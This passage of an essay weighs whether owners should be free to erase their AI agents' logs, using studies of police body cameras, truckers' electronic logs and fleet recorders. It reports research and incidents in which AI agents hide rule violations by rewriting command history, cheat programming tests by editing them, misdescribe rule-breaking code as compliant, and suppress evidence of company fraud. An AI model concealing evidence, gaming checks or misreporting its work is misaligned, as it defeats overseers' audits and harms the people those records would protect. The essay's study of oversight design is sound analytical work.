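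The study doesn't test a power to erase, because Wikipedia's readers couldn't delete what the agency held. An owner who worries about the copy on a model company's servers will get little comfort from wiping her own computer. If she worries about her family reading the log, erasing her copy helps, though automatic deletion might reassure her just as well.

Being recorded can also make people more careful without making them passive. *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier experiment in Mesa, Arizona, which used nearly 3,700 field reports from 100 police officers. Officers with cameras were less likely than those without to stop and search people or make arrests, but they gave more citations and started more encounters. Whether such caution is a loss depends on the activity, since most people would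 welcome it in a police search but not in a conversation at home.

### Cameras that officers could switch off

Ariel and colleagues' study bears on what happens when the people being recorded can decide what the camera captures. They analysed ten trials in eight police departments, with 2,122 officers. Each week the researchers randomly assigned shifts to "cameras on" or "cameras off", for a total of 4,915 shifts. In a "cameras on" shift, officers were supposed to film every encounter from the moment they left their vehicle and to tell people that they were filming.

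On average across the ten trials, the cameras didn't measurably change how often officers used force. *Wearing body cameras increases assaults against officers* reports this as its main result and also found that assaults on officers rose. But many officers hadn't followed the filming rules, so the researchers grouped the trials by how much discretion officers had used.

| Officers' discretion over the cameras | Trials | Use of force in camera shifts, compared with other shifts |
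|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 37 percent lower |
| In camera shifts only | 3 | 71 percent higher |
| In both kinds of shift | 4 | No measurable difference |

This evidence against letting people control their own records is weaker than it looks, because nobody assigned discretion at random. Departments that enforced the filming rule may have been better run in other ways. Two of the three trials without discretion were also very small, with 22 and 23 officers.

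The 71 percent rise is hard to explain. Ariel and colleagues speculate that officers switched their cameras on when an encounter was already turning violent, and that this inflamed it. Only the inflaming could raise the total, since the researchers counted all force during a shift, whether or not a camera was running. The rise could also reflect fuller reporting, because the counts came from officers' own reports, and an officer who knows that a video exists may report force he would otherwise have left out. The researchers assumed that such errors were equally common in both kinds of shift, but cameras could easily have changed that.

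Later work gives the idea some support. A review of 30 studies, summarised by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, found that cameras may not substantially change most behaviour but that limiting officers' discretion may reduce their use of force.

An owner deleting a log already knows what happened, so she can be far more selective than an officer who has to decide whether to film before knowing how an encounter will end. The trials are relevant to people who operate machines, such as someone steering a robot by remote control, and if anything they understate what a power to erase would allow. We can learn very little from them about a machine acting on its own, because it has no temper to control when it is being filmed.

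### Truckers who could no longer rewrite their logs

On December 18, 2017, the United States made electronic logging devices (ELDs) compulsory for nearly all long-distance trucks. Paper logbooks had been much easier to falsify, so the mandate took away some of drivers' power over their own records. In *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) estimated the mandate's effects by comparing changes over time at small trucking firms, which had mostly put off buying ELDs, with changes at large firms that had used them for years.

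The University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* reports the main figures from four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. Firms with a single truck had 43 percent fewer violations of the limits on working hours but 26 percent more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. Small firms' crashes didn't fall and may have risen, although the government had expected the mandate to prevent 1,844 crashes a year.

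The researchers think drivers hurried to make up for lost hours, since most earn more by driving more miles. Criminologists call this offence displacement, where people stop breaking a monitored rule and break another one instead. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects better records to make behaviour safer. An ELD records hours, but research links fatal truck crashes more closely to unsafe driving than to fatigue.

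The study also bears on whether people misuse power over a record. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an earlier MHL News account by the same researchers, reports that inspectors found an intentional violation in 10.6 percent of inspections of independent owner-operators before the mandate, and in 6.0 percent once the government strictly enforced it. These violations include driving too long as well as false and missing logs, so the figures don't measure falsification alone. Still, it appears that only a minority of people will break the rules for money when they control the evidence. The researchers suggest that some violations continued because inspections are rare.

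Pilots seem to behave better, since the lost cockpit recordings that US investigators have counted were overwritten. One reason may be that a blank recorder is easier to notice after an incident than a neat but false logbook page.

These results are limited because the comparison group had only eight large firms, the data covers less than nine months after the mandate, and inspectors record only the violations they find. Displacement by truckers also doesn't show that machines will do the same. A car has no wages to make up, but a company under pressure to improve one logged measure of its robots' safety might well neglect something that isn't logged.

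### Crash recorders in company fleets

An older study was more encouraging. In *Traffic accident reduction by monitoring driver behaviour with in-car data recorders*, Wouters and Bos (2000) followed 840 vehicles in company fleets, 270 of them with recorders. The vehicles had 1,836 accidents over about 3,100 vehicle-years. The researchers estimated that recorders reduced accidents by about 20 percent, though the effect varied with the type of transport and the fleet's earlier safety record.

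SWOV, the Dutch road-safety institute that ran the trial, is frank about the study's weaknesses in *Black box study shows a reduction in the number of accidents* (1997). Fleet owners volunteered and paid for their own recorders, so assignment was not random. The researchers strengthened the comparison by matching seven groups of vehicles with twelve control groups and collecting data for at least a year before and after installation, but the sample was small and the margins of error were wide. Owners willing to pay for recorders may also have been making other efforts to improve safety.

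Drivers in the trial also knew that their employers could confront them with their data. The result therefore reflects the combined effect of recording and knowing that someone might look. Nobody reads a private car's event data recorder (EDR) unless there is a crash, so it probably has much less effect on ordinary driving. For an automated car, the equivalent of confronting the driver would be an engineer studying the log and correcting the software. That could work better than talking to a driver, since one correction can reach every car, but only if the engineer receives the log.

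### When more audits lead to more concealment

None of these studies varied how easily people could destroy evidence. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) addresses that question with a theoretical model of an AI agent that can break a rule and also choose how much to hide, for example by rewriting its command history. Much of the model also applies to people.

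It builds on a standard idea from the economics of crime, that someone breaks a rule if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. In an invented example, breaking a rule is worth 10 to the agent and the penalty is 100. An audit always catches a violation that the agent hasn't hidden. By giving up 2 of that gain, the agent can hide the violation and reduce the chance that an audit catches it to one in five.

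| Share of cases audited | Expected payoff from violating openly | Expected payoff from violating and hiding it | What the agent does | Chance of catching a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 − 2 = 8 | 8 − 0.4 = 7.6 | Violates openly | 2% |
| 5% | 10 − 5 = 5 | 8 − 1 = 7 | Violates and hides it | 1% |
| 45% | 10 − 45 = −35 | 8 − 9 = −1 | Obeys | None to catch |

Raising the audit rate from 2 percent to 5 percent gives the auditor more work but halves the chance of catching the agent. Other agents with less to gain may stop breaking the rule at 5 percent, so the extra audits could still be worthwhile. But the agents that continue are harder to catch, and their efforts to hide can further harm other people.

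In general, audits deter the agent if their frequency *p* satisfies this condition for every way of hiding the violation:

```
p > (g − c) / (d × S)
```

Here *g* is the gain, *c* is the cost of hiding, *d* is the chance that an audit still finds the evidence, and *S* is the penalty. In the example, (10 − 2) / (0.2 × 100) gives 40 percent. Raising the penalty to 1,000 would lower that to 4 percent, so severe penalties can replace frequent audits.

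The formula fails when the agent can destroy all the evidence, because *d* is then zero. If erasing the evidence reduces its payoff by 4, the agent still gains 6, however often anyone audits and however large the penalty is. The only remedies left are to preserve the evidence, increase what the agent loses by erasing it, or reduce what the agent gains by breaking the rule. For an AI agent stuck on an impossible task, the last could mean giving it credit for stopping.

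Even when the evidence survives, rare audits work only if the agent can't find out beforehand which cases will be audited. In the Hugging Face attack, the evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it, but Gans and Holden argue that this condition was not met. OpenAI had fixed its grading method in advance, so the agents stood to gain from investigating it. The penalty they expected was also small, since disqualification could deprive them only of credit for the task.

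The paper contains no data, and its agents calculate better than most people do. Still, erasure is probably a worse problem with human owners than with AI models. A company can make a penalty in training as large as it likes, but a court can't collect more than an owner has, so it matters more that the evidence survives.

Experiments on AI models suggest that behavior depends on more than threats. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), models worked on programming tasks that they could pass by cheating, for example by editing the tests. A stated threat of review deterred only one model in the main experiment, while a one-sentence statement of the rule stopped the cheating in every model. Models that cheated also gave unreliable accounts of what they had done, and 22 percent of reports described rule-breaking code as compliant. Perhaps a plain instruction not to delete anything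 after an accident would likewise influence owners more than a large fine, but this experiment can't show that.

Agents may also erase records on someone else's behalf. *AI Agents Cover Fraud and Crime* (2026) reports simulations in which agents told to maximise a company's profit usually chose to suppress evidence of fraud and violence. An owner who can delete a log may pass that power to an agent by giving it full access to her files, which is another reason to keep the log out of the agent's reach.

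### The household agent, before and after its mistake

The woman with the household agent should be free to erase its log after an uneventful month. Nobody needs it as evidence, she has no harm to hide, and deleting it benefits the people who write to her.

The agent may have made a mistake during that month that nobody has discovered, in which case erasing the log would destroy evidence. But she doesn't know about the mistake either, so she can't be choosing to destroy that evidence, and the loss is no worse than it would be under automatic deletion. A rule that prevented this loss would require keeping every household's log for as long as a mistake might stay hidden. That seems to sacrifice far too much privacy for the few cases in which it would help.

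Once she learns that the confidential file went to the wrong person, she has a motive to erase the log, which may hold the only record of her click on the approval. She should have to keep the part about the file until the man the file describes has had a fair chance to find out what happened, but she should remain free to delete the rest.

"The part that concerns the file" is hard to define. It clearly includes the instruction, approval and delivery. But if the agent took the wrong address from an old message, that message is also evidence, and so is everything else that was in the model's context when it chose the address. She should therefore keep the whole session. To protect her friends' privacy, an investigator could search the session for the address and read only the relevant entries.

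A log helps this man only after the damage is done. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, distinguishes between setting an agent's limits beforehand, watching it work, and reconstructing what it did afterward. A rule allowing the agent to send confidential files only to a short list of addresses would probably have protected him better than any log.

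### A person fleeing abuse

Suppose a woman leaves a violent husband and needs to delete her location history from the family's car and their shared online account because it could lead him to where she is staying. She can't wait 30 days for automatic deletion, and if deletion requires the consent of a second person on the account, she would have to ask her husband. In a case like this, the argument for erasure holds, and she should be able to erase the history immediately and without anyone else's consent.

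But it supports giving the power to erase to the person the record describes, who may not be the owner. If the car is in her husband's name, an owner's power to erase would do nothing for her, and he could use it to delete the evidence that he had looked at where she had driven.

The remedy is to let her delete her location history but prevent him from erasing the list of people who viewed her location. She may want copies of both records if she asks a court to order him to stay away, and she could give them to a lawyer before she deletes anything.

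A visible deletion marker would be dangerous here, since it would tell him that she had left and roughly when. If the system keeps a marker, it should hide it from other users of the account. If she hit a cyclist on the way, the cyclist would need a record of her speed and braking, but not her destination. The European EDR, which stores no location, shows that a record can provide this evidence without revealing where she went.

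### A journalist's agent

A journalist uses an agent to transcribe interviews, search leaked documents and check drafts. Its log contains the name of an official who could go to prison for talking to her. Merely keeping the log puts the official at risk, because the same police and courts that would use it to investigate an accident could also use it to identify her source.

She should be able to delete the official's name as soon as she no longer needs it. She has to do this before a court demands the log, because deleting the name after that would destroy evidence in a legal dispute, and she would have to fight the demand openly instead. Deleting the name from her own log also doesn't remove it from a model company's copy, which a court could order the company to preserve, as happened to OpenAI. For such work, she would do better to run the model on her own computer.

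Now suppose the agent invents a damaging quotation, she publishes it, and the politician who supposedly said it sues her. The log could show whether the words came from a recording or from the model. He has a good claim to that evidence, and it might show that she was careful. If she had replaced the official's name with a code from the start and stored the key elsewhere, she could delete the key without losing the history of the quotation.

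That doesn't work if the dispute is about who the source was. A judge could examine the evidence privately, but a source may have no reason to trust a judge in the country he is accusing. In that case I think early deletion is justified, even though some politicians will lose evidence that would have vindicated them. Otherwise sources would have to rely on a promise she might not be able to keep.

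### Positions between free erasure and none

Four compromises are meant to give each side some of what it wants. They respond to different premises, so a weakness in one isn't necessarily a weakness in another.

| Position | Private life and free speech | Theft, seizure and misuse | Log as the only witness | Motive to erase | Unnoticed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasable until an event | Protects ordinary days | Prevents it for whatever the owner has erased | Preserves the log if the lock works in time | Removes the chance to act on it | No help if nothing triggers the lock |
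| Split custody | Weakens the owner's control | May add a copy to steal or seize | Preserves the log | Owner can't act on it alone | Second holder notices |
| Limits on use | Helps if people trust the limits | Reduces misuse but not theft | No effect | Reduces it | No effect |
| Deletion that leaves a marker | Protects the content, less so the pattern | Prevents it for the content | Loses the content | Makes acting on it riskier | Makes the loss visible |

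A log that the owner can erase until some event locks it fits the two arguments best, because she loses the power to erase at about the time she acquires a motive to use it. Air bag deployment is a good trigger for the lock in a serious crash, but a computer has no equivalent signal when an email goes to the wrong person. The log would have to lock when someone complains or when the owner learns of the mistake. She may learn of it before anyone else does, and the lock would then depend on her honesty, so a dishonest owner could still erase the log.

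Split custody deals with dishonesty by giving a copy or a veto to a second holder, who must be independent. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) analyses a hypothetical company whose agent checks invoices. If the company's own audit team repeated the work with a second agent of the same model family, using the provider's logs, the audit would get the lowest grade for independence, the same as if the first agent reported on itself. This is an analysis rather than an experiment, but the same problem arises in a household, where the company that supplies the model is a doubtful second holder if its model may be to blame.

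If an owner can't erase her log, encryption can't fully protect her privacy. Suppose the log's key is split into three parts, any two of which can open the log, and the owner holds one. She can't erase the log by destroying her part, because the other two still work, but this also means their holders can read the log without her. Any arrangement that stops her from erasing the log on her own must let some combination of other people open it. She can only choose people who are unlikely to combine their parts without good reason, and a journalist facing her own government may be unable to find such people.

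Limits on how records may be used can address the fear of misuse without destroying the records. Pilots accept cockpit recorders partly because the law restricts the use of recordings to discipline them, and a driver who knew that nobody could use a log against her would have little reason to erase it. But a person injured by that driver may need the log to bring a claim against her, and a limit strict enough to remove her reason for erasing it would also deny the injured person that evidence. These limits suit safety investigations better than lawsuits, and they protect people better from employers and advertisers than from thieves.

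A deletion marker lets the owner erase the record but makes it harder for her to hide what she did. In the terms of Gans and Holden's model, evidence of concealment survives after the evidence of the violation is gone, so she can still be penalised for concealing it. If a court presumes that an unexplained deletion after an accident hid something unfavourable, erasing may gain the owner nothing. But the injured person can't learn what happened from the marker, and that may matter more to him than winning the case.

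Another apparent compromise, keeping a summary and deleting the full log, would protect privacy, but whoever writes the summary has to guess what later questions will be. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026), which tests summaries of agents' actions as a cheaper way to check for rule violations, advises organisations to keep the full records too, because a fact missing from the summary would be lost to every later check. A summary of the household agent's morning might well record that it sent the file but omit the address.

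For that household, it is probably best to allow free erasure until the woman learns of a mistake, and then require her to keep the session. Someone else would hold a marker of recent deletions, to cover the period when only she knows about the mistake. Such a marker would be wrong for the woman fleeing her husband, because her safety may depend on his not noticing that anything was deleted.
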